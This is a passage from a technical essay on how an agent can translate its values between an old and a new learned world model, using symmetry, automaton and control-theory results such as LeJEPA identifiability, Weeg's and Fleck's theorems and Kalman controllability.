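where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much persists. It also assumes that the embedding has exactly N numbers and that training finds the best possible solution. Let h(z) be the embedding of the image that z produces. Then the average squared distance between paired embeddings is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q. An orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, taking some standard lemmas for granted.

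The reason is that nonlinear features are harder to predict. Any output of the network can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which are uncorrelated when the latents are Gaussian. The correlation between consecutive frames is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part, or 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 when ρ = 0.9. The Gaussian requirement fixes each output's total variance at 1, so any variance in the higher parts leaves less for the linear part. If a tenth of the variance is cubic and the rest is linear, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.883, and the average squared distance for that output rises from 0.2 to 0.234.

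This excludes distortions that the Gaussian requirement would miss. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a spiral, which rotates each point about the origin by an angle proportional to the point's distance from the origin. A Gaussian cloud keeps its shape under this transformation, so a single collection of images can't reveal it. But the spiral can move nearby points far apart, which increases the distance between paired embeddings.

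In a wider class of worlds, where the latents are independent, keep the same distribution over time and each move with additive noise, the result holds only if the latents are Gaussian. This is a strong condition, though Klindt and colleagues argue that many important quantities are sums of small effects and so tend to be roughly Gaussian. They accept that this is an argument and not evidence. They also prove that small departures from the best solution cause only small errors in h.

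### What the experiments found

The method worked very well on artificial data that met the assumptions. Klindt and colleagues passed known latents through a nonlinear function and measured R², the share of the latents' variance that a linear readout of the embedding recovered. R² was over 99.9% for 2 to 2,048 latents, compared with 73% to 78% for a linear readout of the raw observations. It fell to 66% with 4,096 latents, but rose to 99.9% when they processed 1,024 examples at a time instead of 256.

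Their experiment with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is more worrying. They trained the same kind of network on images of the arm under two conditions. In the first, they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution that treats all directions alike and let them drift as the theorem requires. In the second, they took the angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets.

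| Source of the images | First joint angle (R²) | Second joint angle (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sampling, ρ = 0.9 or more | 0.95 (both angles together) | 0.95 (both angles together) |
| Goal-directed policy, 1 frame apart | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Goal-directed policy, 8 frames apart | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Goal-directed policy, 64 frames apart | 0.55 | 0.77 |

When the network was trained on goal-directed movement with frames one step apart, a linear readout could recover almost nothing about the second joint. Even with frames eight steps apart, a linear function of the joint angles explained only half of the variance in the embedding. It is unclear which assumption mattered most, because the policy's movements broke several at once: the angles were not Gaussian, one joint changed faster than the other, and the angles wrapped around at the joints' limits. An agent that is good at pursuing its goal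 will tend to collect data of this kind, from a small and unrepresentative part of the possible states. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk.

The size of the embedding matters too. In a world with eight latents, a network with fewer than eight outputs kept some directions in the space of latents and lost the rest. Klindt and colleagues could not explain why it kept the ones it did. An agent that moved to a smaller model might therefore lose the quantity it valued. If the embedding is much larger than the number of latents, the Gaussian requirement does not by itself determine which part of the embedding contains the latents, according to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026).

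### When the remaining rotation matters

Suppose the latents are the temperature and humidity of a greenhouse, and a programmer wants an agent to keep the temperature up. LeJEPA might give the agent a model whose two coordinates are equal mixtures of temperature and humidity. If the programmer takes the first coordinate for temperature, the agent will work just as hard to make the greenhouse humid. All rotations fit the images equally well, so more images won't help, but the programmer could use a few thermometer readings to find which combination of the coordinates tracks temperature.

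Klindt and colleagues prove that if rotating the latents doesn't change a cost, the best plan in the learned model is also the best plan in the true one. They test this by giving the agent a picture of the state it should reach and having it minimise the distance between the embeddings of that picture and its current state. Across 30 pairs of starts and goals, plans made with the Gaussian-trained network were statistically indistinguishable from plans made with the true joint angles. This works because the same network encodes both the goal and the current state, so any rotation applies to both and leaves the distance between them unchanged.

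An agent can use the same method to translate between two learned models if it still has both networks. It feeds the same images to each and fits the rotation that turns the new embeddings into the old ones. More generally, if every image determines the state in both models, the fixed observation channel determines the translation. The agent can work out what image a new state would produce and use the old network to find the matching old state, although that network may be unreliable on images unlike those it trained on. Translation is harder in the ring because eleven rooms look the same, and even with an endless record of readings the agent could not rule out the mirror-image translation.

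*DSReg* (2026) aims for a stronger result than LeJEPA's by having the learner recover each latent separately, leaving only their order and signs undetermined. For eight latents, that would replace infinitely many rotations with 8! × 2⁸, or 10,321,920, possibilities. The programmer would still have to find out which coordinate is temperature and whether it rises or falls as the greenhouse warms.

### Valuing the readings themselves

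An agent could avoid all these ambiguities by valuing only its own readings, as AIXI does. A symmetry that preserves the readings also preserves any utility function defined on them. If the agent in the ring gets a utility of 1 for the reading "red" and 0 for "plain", it doesn't need to translate its values into the new model.

But this is a different goal. The agent wanted to be in room 0, where the camera reads "plain", as it does in ten other rooms. Using whole sequences of readings doesn't help, because "red" followed by three "plain" readings could leave the agent in room 0, 2, 4 or 6. Even if the agent had wanted to be in room 3, where the camera reads "red", it could get that reading anywhere by hanging a red board in front of the camera. De Blanc objects to goals defined in terms of observations because they allow this kind of manipulation. He adds that humans and other animals learn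 partly, but not entirely, from reward signals.

As a compromise, the agent could permanently use its old model to interpret its readings. It would score each history of actions and readings by the expected utility under the old model, given that history. This takes account of the world and not just the readings, and it needs no translation, but it fails when the agent needs a new model. In de Blanc's corridor, if an agent walks three steps right from the left end and does not reach the right end, its history is impossible under its old model. The old model then makes no prediction about where the agent is, so the history gets no score. If the old model allowed for occasional errors, the history would get a score, but the agent would have to attribute every sign of the fifth location to a slipping wheel or a faulty sensor.

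## How do labelled actions remove symmetries?

So far, the trolley has carried the agent around the ring. Suppose the agent now moves itself, using two actions. "Clockwise" takes it from room i to room i + 1, and "anticlockwise" takes it from room i to room i − 1, with room 0 following room 11. The agent sends the same two signals for these actions before and after it changes models, so a translation now has to match what each signal does as well as which rooms are adjacent.

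Write s·a for the state that action a leads to from state s. An automorphism σ respects the actions if

σ(s·a) = σ(s)·a

for every state s and every action a. In words, relabelling and then acting gives the same state as acting and then relabelling. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv (2015), in *Symmetries of automata*, call such maps state-automorphisms, because they relabel only the states and leave the inputs alone.

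Rotations of the ring pass this test. A rotation by k sends room i to room i + k, so moving clockwise and then rotating leads to room i + k + 1, and so does rotating and then moving clockwise. A reflection sends room i to room k − i for some k. Moving clockwise and then reflecting leads to room k − i − 1, but reflecting and then moving clockwise leads to room k − i + 1. These rooms are two doorways apart, so all 12 reflections fail, and 12 of the 24 symmetries remain. (The reflections would pass if the agent could also swap the names of its moves, as in the looser symmetries that *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes.)

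Labelling the moves does not by itself help an agent that wants to be in room 0. Wherever a reflection sends room 0, some rotation sends it there too, so the valued room could still be any of the twelve. Labels do help an agent that values rooms 0, 1 and 3, because a reflection reverses the order of the gaps between those rooms, which no rotation does. The number of rival utility functions for that goal falls from 24 to 12.

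The labelled moves are much more useful combined with the red door in room 3. The door alone left one reflection, which swaps room 0 with room 6, and the moves rule it out.

| What stays fixed besides adjacency | Symmetries left | Rooms that could be the valued room 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 12 |
| The two moves | 12 | 12 |
| The red door | 2 | 2 |
| The two moves and the red door | 1 | 1 |

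In either model, the agent can now describe the valued room as the one it reaches by going to the red door and moving anticlockwise three times.

Labelled actions also help with Newman's problem of not knowing which relation to preserve. The red door labels only one room, leaving 11! possible maps, but an action labels a relation between rooms. The new model specifies where "clockwise" leads from each new room, and only 12 of the 479,001,600 one-to-one maps match those moves to the clockwise moves in the old model. The agent doesn't need to find adjacency separately, since two rooms adjoin if one of its moves leads from one to the other.

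### Why n states allow at most n symmetries

The ring has 12 rooms and 12 symmetries that respect the moves. A deterministic system of 12 states can't have more than 12 such symmetries if the agent can get from every state to every other, because where a symmetry sends one state determines where it sends all the others.

To prove this, let σ and τ be two symmetries that respect the actions, and suppose they send some state s₀ to the same place. Take any other state s. The agent can reach s from s₀ by some sequence of actions, for example a, then b, then c, so s = s₀·a·b·c. Applying the definition once for each action gives

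σ(s) = σ(s₀)·a·b·c and τ(s) = τ(s₀)·a·b·c.

Since σ(s₀) = τ(s₀), the right-hand sides are equal, so σ and τ also agree on s, and therefore everywhere. With n states, there are only n places to send s₀, so there are at most n symmetries.

Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv prove this for maps between two different automata, which are machines that change state in response to inputs, so the bound also covers translations. If a translation respects the actions exactly, the old state it assigns to one new state determines the rest. There are therefore at most as many translations as old states, even if the new model is much more detailed. Suppose the new model of the ring also records whether a hallway lamp is on, which gives it 24 states, and the agent has a third action, "switch", that does nothing in the old model. There are still only 12 translations, each of which ignores the lamp and rotates the rooms.

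The proof also gives the agent a way to find every such translation. The agent picks one new state and guesses which old state corresponds to it. It then follows the actions in both models until it finds a contradiction or has matched every state, and repeats this with each other old state as the guess. With 1,000 states in each model and four actions, this takes at most four million checks, although the number of one-to-one maps between the models has over 2,500 digits.

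Reachability is essential. If the agent's model contains two rings of 12 rooms with no way between them, a symmetry can rotate each ring independently and also swap the two, which gives 12 × 12 × 2 = 288 symmetries for 24 states. But the agent need not be able to reverse everything it does, as long as it can reach all the states from some starting state. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv give a four-state example that we can picture as two rooms, each with a trapdoor to its own cell. One action moves the agent between the rooms and does nothing in the cells. The other drops it into the cell below, from which it can't return. The only symmetry apart from the identity swaps the two rooms and, at the same time, the two cells.

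### Weeg's and Fleck's results

Results of this kind date from the early 1960s. G. P. Weeg and A. C. Fleck each wrote an unpublished paper on automata at Michigan State University's Computer Laboratory in May 1961. Weeg then published *The Structure of an Automaton and Its Operation-Preserving Transformation Group* in 1962, and Fleck published *On the Automorphism Group of an Automaton* in 1965.

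*On the group of automorphisms of strongly connected automata* (Barnes, 1970) describes a result of Weeg's about strongly connected automata, in which every state is reachable from every other. If such an automaton has n states and m symmetries, the states divide into n/m blocks of m states each, where each block contains the states that the symmetries carry to one another. So m must divide n. A building with 13 rooms in which the agent can get from any room to any other therefore has either 13 symmetries or none apart from the identity.

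Weeg also showed that if two states are in the same block, exactly the same sequences of actions lead back to each of them. This gives the agent a simple way to tell that two states are not interchangeable. If moving left leaves one state unchanged but changes another, no symmetry can take the first state to the second. Barnes proved that the agent has to compare only finitely many sequences.

According to *Note Concerning the Algebraic Theory of Automata*, every symmetry of a strongly connected automaton is a regular permutation, meaning that all its cycles have the same length. For example, rotating the ring by three rooms moves the rooms in three cycles of four. If a symmetry leaves any state in place, that state is a cycle of length one, so all the other cycles also have length one and the symmetry is the identity.

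A single unique state is therefore enough to remove every symmetry. The red door does this, and a jammed doorway would too. Blocking the doorway between rooms 11 and 0 turns the ring into a row, which still has a flip symmetry when the moves are unlabelled. Labelling the moves removes it, because room 11 is the only room where "clockwise" leaves the agent in place. Few real buildings are so regular that every room has a perfect double, so labelled actions will usually leave very little ambiguity in a deterministic model.

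However, the only exact translation can still be wrong. If the new model records the blockage three doorways too far round, as in the earlier example, the wrong translation still fits perfectly, including the labels, and is now the only one that does. The agent would have less reason to suspect a mistake than if it had found two equally good translations.

### The corridor without sensors

De Blanc's corridor is a row of locations, so it has a mirror symmetry. In his example, the readings at the two ends were enough to rule out the mirror image, but the labelled moves rule it out without any readings. In the four-location corridor, "left" leaves an agent at location 1, the left end, where it is. The flip sends location 1 to location 4, where "left" moves the agent one step inwards. Starting from location 1, moving left and then flipping leads to location 4, while flipping and then moving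 left leads to location 3.

The same thing happens in de Blanc's sum. If P is the matrix that flips the corridor, then PT₀ᴸP⁻¹ is T₀ᴿ, the matrix for moving right. If both models have the same four locations and the agent uses the flip as its translation, the sum compares the true results of "left" with the results of "right". These differ in every location, so the divergence is infinite even if we delete both sensor terms.

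One of Fleck's theorems, which Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv extended, also rules out any symmetry of the corridor that respects the moves. It implies that a finite system has such a symmetry only if repeating some sequence of actions can take the agent round a cycle of two or more states. Repeating "clockwise" does this in the ring, but no sequence does it in the corridor, because two agents that make the same moves can never overtake each other. If a sequence takes an agent to the right the first time, repeating it can't bring the agent back, so the agent must eventually end each repetition in the same place.

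Because of the walls, moving left three times takes the agent to the left end from anywhere in the four-location corridor. A sequence that ends in the same state wherever it starts removes all the symmetries of a deterministic system, provided the agent can reach every other state from that one. Suppose the sequence w always leads to the state r. Then σ(r) = σ(s·w) = σ(s)·w = r, so σ leaves r in place and must be the identity. A robot that can always drive back to its charging station has such a sequence. The ring has none, because the same moves from two different rooms always end in two different rooms.

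When the corridor turns out to have five locations, no translation respects the moves exactly. Suppose φ did. "Left" leaves the new left end in place, so φ must send it to the old left end. Moving right from there, φ must send new locations 2, 3, 4 and 5 to old locations 2, 3, 4 and 4. But moving left from new location 5 leads to new location 4, which φ sends to old location 4, whereas moving left from old location 4 leads to old location 3. Sending each new location to a probability distribution over old ones doesn't help, because the same steps force every probability to be 0 or 1. This is consistent with the bound of n, which is only an upper limit.

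This is why de Blanc needed an approximate fit. The long-run effects of the moves still distinguish the ends, because in both corridors an agent that keeps moving right reaches the right end and stays there. If it values being there, it can find the same place in the new corridor without looking.

### When actions have random results

The proof assumed that each action leads from a given state to one particular state. In a stochastic model, a symmetry σ respects an action if the action is as likely to lead from σ(s) to σ(s′) as from s to s′, for all states s and s′. This condition is weaker, and many more symmetries can satisfy it.

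Suppose a hall leads to two identical-looking rooms, A and B. From the hall, the action "enter" leads to each room with probability 1/2, and from either room "leave" leads back to the hall. Otherwise the actions do nothing. The agent can get from every state to every other, yet swapping A with B respects both actions and leaves the hall in place without being the identity. The proof fails because "enter" doesn't lead from the hall to a single state, so where a symmetry sends the hall no longer determines where it sends A. The bound of n fails too, because if "enter" led to one of four such rooms with equal probability, any rearrangement of the four would respect the actions, giving 24 symmetries for five states.

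Labelled actions still limit the symmetries when their results are random, as long as the possible results of an action have different probabilities. Suppose "clockwise" works 90% of the time in the ring and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A symmetry must then send the 90% result to the 90% result, so the agent can follow the most likely results as if the model were deterministic, and the bound of 12 still holds. A biased coin in the hall would distinguish A from B in the same way. But if the agent can't tell the rooms apart, it couldn't have learned from experience which way the coin was biased.

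The ambiguity between A and B may not affect what the agent does. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) proves that if rearranging the parts of a system changes neither the transition probabilities nor the starting distribution, it doesn't change the probability of any complete history. By the same reasoning, an agent that starts in the hall is always as likely to be in A as in B, whatever it does. Every plan therefore has the same expected utility whether the agent's values are translated as favouring A or B. The expected utilities would differ if the agent found a back door that led only to A.

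Physical systems can have the same kind of ambiguity. *Extrinsic thermodynamic geometry, symmetry, and the cost of constraint* (2026) includes an example with two spins, each pointing up or down, which gives four states. The spins point in opposite directions in two of these states, and swapping those two is a symmetry. As long as the controls also affect both states in the same way, the system behaves as if it had only three states, with the opposed pair counting as one. An agent that could act on just one of the spins would be able to tell the two states apart. So it matters how precisely the agent can aim its actions, as well as how many it has.

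### Pushes in a continuous space

Many learned models describe a state as a list of numbers instead of a numbered room. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) prove a matching result for such models in *Properties from Mechanisms*. Their "mechanism" is a function that maps each state to the next. If a learner knows the mechanism, and each image it receives determines the state, it can recover the latent states only up to the invertible maps that commute with the mechanism. Changing metres to inches, for example, may commute with the laws of motion.

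If several known mechanisms operate at different times, only the maps that commute with all of them remain possible. Labelled actions with known effects are such mechanisms, so each action can rule out some maps that the others allow. An action that never changes anything rules out no maps, because every map commutes with it.

The linear case shows how much each action contributes. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study a world in which

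z′ = Az + Ba + noise.

Here z is a list of d latent numbers, and a lists how strongly the agent applies each of its m kinds of action. The matrix A describes how the state changes when the agent does not act. Each column of B is the direction in which one kind of action pushes the state. The LeJEPA theorem covers a world without actions. In that world, A is ρI, a multiple of the identity matrix, and every orthogonal matrix is a symmetry.

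Suppose an orthogonal matrix M is still a symmetry once there are actions. Then relabelling and acting must give the same result in either order, so

M(Az + Ba) = A(Mz) + Ba

for every z and a. Setting z = 0 gives MB = B, and setting a = 0 gives MA = AM. The matrix M therefore leaves the direction of every push unchanged. It also leaves the delayed effects of a push unchanged, because MAB = AMB = AB, and repeating this step gives MAᵏB = AᵏB for every k. So M leaves every column of the matrix

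[B, AB, A²B, …, Aᵈ⁻¹B]

in place. If this matrix has rank d, its columns span the whole space, and M must be the identity.

Control theorists call a system controllable if this matrix has rank d. Without noise, an agent could then steer the state from zero to any other value within d steps. The derivation is the same as the one for automata, with z = 0 as the starting state. A matrix always sends zero to zero, so the image of the starting state is already known and only one symmetry can remain. The argument doesn't require M to be orthogonal, so it also excludes matrices that stretch or shear the space.

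How much ambiguity is left in a system that is not controllable depends on A and B. Suppose A = ρI, the noise is equally strong in every direction, and the agent has m actions that push in independent directions. Every M commutes with ρI, so the only condition left is MB = B. The matrix M must keep the m directions of the pushes fixed but can rotate or reflect the remaining d − m dimensions in any way. Mathematicians write O(d − m) for this set of rotations and reflections. In three dimensions, the possibilities are:

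| Independent actions (m) | Remaining symmetries | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | O(3) | Any rotation or reflection about the origin |
| 1 | O(2) | Rotations about the direction of the push, and reflections in planes that contain it |
| 2 | O(1), two maps | Nothing, or a reflection in the plane of the two pushes |
| 3 | The identity | Nothing |

With two actions, the agent has gone from infinitely many symmetries to two.

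An agent may need far fewer than d actions if A mixes the dimensions. For example, the state of a cart on a long straight track consists of its position and speed, and the only action is to push it. A push changes the speed at once, and the speed changes the position a moment later, so B and AB point in different directions and one action determines both dimensions.

It matters that M sends zero to zero because a relabelling could otherwise add a constant c to every state, which respects the actions if Ac = c. Moving the zero point of the cart's track is a shift of this kind, because pushes have the same effect everywhere along the track. Like the rotations of the ring, these shifts remain possible unless something else marks a position, such as knowing where the cart is now. If every part of the state instead drifts back towards a resting value, as it does when A = ρI and ρ is less than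 1, the only solution is c = 0. The resting state then removes the symmetry, as the wall at the end of the corridor does.

The derivation above doesn't cover nonlinear relabellings, which might also respect the actions. Ahuja and colleagues deal with them in one important case, where z′ = Az + b and b takes at least d + 1 known values whose differences are linearly independent. An agent that had d independent pushes and could also do nothing would provide such values. Under some further technical conditions, including that A has d different eigenvalues, the only ambiguity left is an added constant. If the learner knows the form of the mechanism but not A or the values of b, it can recover the latents only up to a linear transformation and a constant.

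### Why a hidden rotation need not confuse two models

Zhang and colleagues write the dynamics of a learned model as QAQᵀ and QB, where Q is an unknown orthogonal matrix relating the model to the true latent state. Theorems of this kind show that a model is correct up to a rotation or reflection. The agent can still translate its values without knowing Q, because it only needs to know how its new model relates to its old one, and it can work that out from what its actions do in each.

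Let A₀ and B₀ be the matrices of the old model, and A₁ and B₁ those of the new one. The translation is now a matrix R that takes new states to old ones. If both models are correct up to a rotation or reflection, then RB₁ = B₀ and RA₁ = A₀R. Write K₀ for the matrix [B₀, A₀B₀, …] and K₁ for [B₁, A₁B₁, …]. It follows that RK₁ = K₀, and if the system is controllable,

R = K₀K₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The true latent states do not appear in the formula. The textbook chapter *Realization Theory and Algorithms* derives it in proving that any two minimal models with the same input–output behaviour are related by exactly one change of coordinates. (A minimal model is one with as few dimensions as possible.)

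The idea goes back to Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963). Kalman wanted to know how far engineers could identify a system by sending a short pulse into each input and recording the outputs. He regarded the state as an abstract quantity with arbitrary coordinates, but inputs and outputs as physical quantities with a definite meaning. De Blanc makes much the same distinction by fixing the motor and sensor alphabets.

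The greenhouse is a simple example. Suppose its temperature and humidity drift back to normal at the same rate, and the agent has a heater and a mister. In the old model, a unit of heating moves the state by (0.6, 0.8) and a unit of misting by (−0.8, 0.6). The programmer had found that temperature was 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second, and wrote the utility function accordingly. In the new model, heating moves the state by (0, 1) and misting by (−1, 0). Only one matrix matches both actions:

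- It sends the new state (0, 1) to the old state (0.6, 0.8).
- It sends the new state (1, 0) to the old state (0.8, −0.6).

This matrix translates the old utility function into the second coordinate of the new model, which is the one the heater changes. The programmer doesn't need any new thermometer readings.

With only the heater, two matrices would fit, because the agent could not tell which direction along the other axis meant more humid. Both would translate the temperature correctly, but an agent that valued humidity would be as likely to dry the greenhouse out as to humidify it. If heating also affected humidity after a delay, the agent could use A₀B₀ and A₁B₁ to tell which direction meant more humid. But if the delayed effect is very small, small errors in either model could give it the wrong sign, so the translation may be uncertain in practice even if the system is controllable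 in principle.

The formula for R uses only the actions and the learned dynamics, so unlike feeding the same images to both networks, it still works if the agent replaces its camera at the same time as its model. If the actions have slightly different effects in the two models, no R fits exactly, but the formula gives the matrix with the smallest total squared error. The formula is much easier to compute than de Blanc's search, although it applies only to linear dynamics.

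The agent has to apply R consistently. Klindt and colleagues point out that planning in rotated coordinates works as long as the encoder, the dynamics and the costs all use the same coordinates. For the standard control problem with quadratic costs, they show that rotating all the matrices together leaves the best action in every state unchanged. An agent that adopted a new encoder and new dynamics but kept its old cost matrix would be pursuing a different goal.

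A more serious limitation is that the agent's actions affect only a small part of the world. Kalman showed that pulses and recordings determine only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. If the greenhouse model also includes the wind speed and cloud cover outside, the agent's actions will not help to distinguish them, but how they change over time may. If they persist for different lengths of time and do not affect each other, the condition MA = AM excludes every mixture of the two and leaves only their signs undetermined. If they persist equally long, the agent would need an instrument whose reading meant the same thing in both models, such as a wind gauge.

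## Do learned world models recover the true state when they are trained on actions?

The agent in the greenhouse translated its values by comparing the heater's effects in its old and new models. This works only if both models get those effects right, which depends on the actions the agent took while it was learning. Most of the theorems on this question date from 2026, but the basic point is older.

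### Still images and transitions

*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) examines what a network can learn from an unordered collection of images. It uses a definition from Irina Higgins and colleagues (2018), under which a good representation includes a rule for how it changes when the world changes. Changing the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then applying the rule. Symmetries that respect an agent's actions must meet the same kind of condition.

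Still images don't show the rule for how actions change the state. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and the action "next" cycles it through the three colours. The order could be red, green, blue or red, blue, green. Both worlds have the same states and can produce exactly the same images, so an agent that valued the colour after red could not tell from the images which colour to value, but it could tell from one recorded transition.

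The theorem overstates how many such worlds there are, though the argument doesn't depend on the number. For one cycle of three colours, its formula gives at least five alternatives to the true world, but there is only one, because the six ways of listing three colours describe just two cycles.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then trained networks on pictures of a disc that could move left, right, up or down on a grid whose opposite edges were joined. One network, trained on still images, learned the disc's two coordinates, up to scale, but not how the moves changed them. A second network learned that from examples of the disc before and after each move. A third, Forward-VAE, learned the coordinates and the moves together and represented each move as a matrix. Its matrices were very close to the ideal ones, with a mean squared difference of about 0.0001.

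The researchers had built in the assumption that horizontal and vertical moves affect separate parts of the representation. Without it, the network still learned what each move did but mixed the horizontal and vertical positions. A network can therefore learn the effects of actions from transitions without learning how to divide the state into its natural parts.

### When prediction recovers the state

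Zhang and colleagues ask when a network can learn both the state and the effects of actions in their linear world, where the next state is z′ = Az + Ba + noise. The learner receives only its own actions and images of the states, not A or B. It trains an encoder h, which turns an image into an embedding, and a predictor F, which predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action. As in LeJEPA, the embeddings must follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Their theorem requires two numbers to be positive, both of which depend on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions).

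One is the representation margin. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the part of the next state that the current state and action predict. Each latent has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of R give the predictable share of the variance in different directions. The margin is

γ = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)².

The margin's first term is the predictable share in the least predictable direction, and the second is the largest predictable share any nonlinear feature can have. If the shares for two latents are 60% and 50%, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. If the second share falls to 30%, the margin is −0.06, and a quadratic function of the first latent is easier to predict than the second latent. A network might then encode the quadratic function instead of the second latent. This can't happen under the conditions of the LeJEPA theorem, because all directions are equally predictable.

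The other number, the transition margin, measures action excitation, which is how much an agent's actions vary once its current state is given. Each state has a covariance matrix for the actions the agent might choose there. The transition margin is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of these matrices over all states. It is zero if the state completely determines some component of the action.

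When both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor that reach the lowest possible loss satisfy

h(g(z)) = Qz and F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa,

where g(z) is the image that state z produces and Q is a single orthogonal matrix. The second equation holds for every action, including those the agent has hardly ever taken. This is because Zhang and colleagues assume that states and actions are jointly Gaussian, which gives every action some probability in every state.

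One experiment tested the representation margin with two latents, two-dimensional actions and four nonlinear ways of turning states into observations. Errors fell as the second latent became more predictable, and they changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero. A positive margin is therefore sufficient but not necessary for recovering the true state. This may be because the embeddings must be Gaussian, and a quadratic function of a Gaussian variable violates that requirement whatever the margin.

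### How a model can get the heater backwards

Suppose z is the greenhouse's temperature relative to normal, a is the amount of heating relative to normal, and

z′ = 0.9z + 0.5a + noise.

The agent always sets a = −0.4z, heating more when it is cold. The temperature then follows z′ = 0.7z + noise, but other models predict the same thing:

| Model | Temperature carried over | Effect of a unit of heating | Prediction when a = −0.4z |
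|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.9z | +0.5 | 0.7z |
| Heater does nothing | 0.7z | 0 | 0.7z |
| Heater cools | 0.5z | −0.5 | 0.7z |

If the agent always chooses a = Kz, its data generally determine A + BK, which engineers call the closed-loop map, but not A and B separately.

The third model would reverse the values of an agent that translated them by comparing the effects of its actions. Heating changes the old state by +0.5 and the new one by −0.5, so the translation R that matches them is −1. An agent that had wanted the greenhouse as warm as possible would now want it as cold as possible. Its only warning would be that R doesn't satisfy RA₁ = A₀R, as a correct translation should, because A is 0.9 in the old model and 0.5 in the new one.

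A little randomness in the agent's actions removes the ambiguity in principle. Suppose the agent sets a = −0.4z + ση, where η is standard Gaussian noise. The transition margin is then σ², so the theorem applies for any σ above zero. But Zhang and colleagues prove that for any small on-policy error, some model has that error and a counterfactual error 1/σ² times as large. The on-policy error is the extra squared error on the actions the agent normally takes. The counterfactual error is the average squared error on actions that differ from the agent's usual choice by random amounts with a variance of 1.

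For σ = 0.1 the factor is 100, and the model in which the heater cools is an example. Its predictions differ from the true model's by 0.1η in magnitude, so its on-policy error is 0.01. For actions one unit away from the usual choice, its predictions are off by one unit, so its counterfactual error is 1. If the temperature has a variance of 1, a perfect model has a squared error of about 0.51 and the false model has about 0.52. An agent that stopped training within 2% of the best possible loss could therefore learn a model in which the heater cools.

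The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. More data would also help. If the agent could observe the temperature directly, estimating the heater's effect to the same precision would take about 100 times as many steps with σ = 0.1 as with σ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues varied σ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall distribution of actions the same. At σ = 0, the networks accurately predicted the results of the agent's usual actions but made large errors on other actions and could not recover A and B separately. Predictions for other actions and the recovery of A and B improved as σ increased. The encoder recovered the state well at every σ, so an agent can represent the state correctly and still be badly wrong about how its actions affect that state. Such an agent should translate its values by feeding the same images to both encoders rather than by comparing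 what its actions do.

The errors also affected planning. Each network chose among 210 six-step action sequences by picking the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to a goal. For each goal, at least one sequence reached it exactly. When the training actions had varied little, the chosen sequence often ended far from where the network had predicted. With enough variation, the average distance from the goal fell to nearly zero.

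### Separating one latent from another

Even with plenty of variation, the matrix Q may leave every coordinate a mixture of temperature and humidity. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) give conditions under which a network recovers each latent separately. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict embeddings instead of pixels. LeJEPA is one of these methods.

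In this setting, each latent depends on some of the previous latents, the action and its own independent noise. The network learns to give the next embedding a high probability given the last embedding and the action, and it treats the next embedding's coordinates as independent of each other given those two inputs. A second part of the training objective spreads the embeddings out.

The main condition is that for d latents there must be 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects, so five latents require 11 actions. Each action gives 2d numbers, which are the first and second derivatives of the log probability density of each latent's next value with respect to that value. Subtracting the numbers for one reference action from those for each of the others gives a 2d × 2d matrix, which must be invertible.

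The theorem then implies that each learned coordinate is an invertible function of a single latent. Each true latent sᵢ can be written as a function Tᵢ of the learned coordinates. Since these coordinates are independent given the past, the mixed second derivative of the log probability with respect to any two of them, zⱼ and zₖ, is zero. Comparing each action with the reference action gives 2d linear equations in 2d unknowns, which include the products ∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ × ∂Tᵢ/∂zₖ. Because the matrix is invertible, all the unknowns must be zero, so no latent can depend on more than one learned coordinate.

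For Gaussian noise, the second derivative is minus one divided by the variance. If actions change only the average next state, the second derivatives are the same for every action, so half the rows of the matrix are zero and the theorem doesn't apply, however many actions there are. This is the case in the linear world that Zhang and colleagues study. The agent can learn which way the heater pushes the state, but it can't learn from pushes alone that temperature and humidity are the natural axes.

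An action that changes the noise can show whether a model has learned the true coordinates or a mixture of them. Suppose the noise in temperature (T) and humidity (H) is uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and opening a window raises the temperature noise's variance to 4. A model might instead use the mixed coordinates (T + H)/√2 and (T − H)/√2. While the window is closed, the noise in these coordinates is also uncorrelated. Opening the window raises their covariance to (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so a model that treats them as independent no longer fits. If opening the window raised both variances to 4, the covariance would stay at zero and the mixed coordinates would still fit perfectly.

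Latents can therefore stay mixed when no action affects them differently, as with the wind and the clouds outside the greenhouse.

The remaining distortion matters for some goals but not others. For example, a learned coordinate could be any increasing or decreasing function of the temperature. An agent that wants the greenhouse as warm as possible needs to know only which end of the scale is hot. An agent that trades temperature against humidity also needs to know how large the temperature differences are. An agent that plans by distance to a goal may do better with a representation that rotates the latents than with one that separates but stretches them.

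The proof also requires training to reach a theoretical minimum of the loss, a condition that Liu and colleagues don't list among the theorem's assumptions. Training can reach this minimum only if the embeddings are spread evenly over a cube, which makes their coordinates independent of one another. If each coordinate is a function of one latent, the latents must also be independent at any given moment, but latents such as temperature and humidity rarely are. The method may still work when the latents are dependent, and the simulations suggest that it often does.

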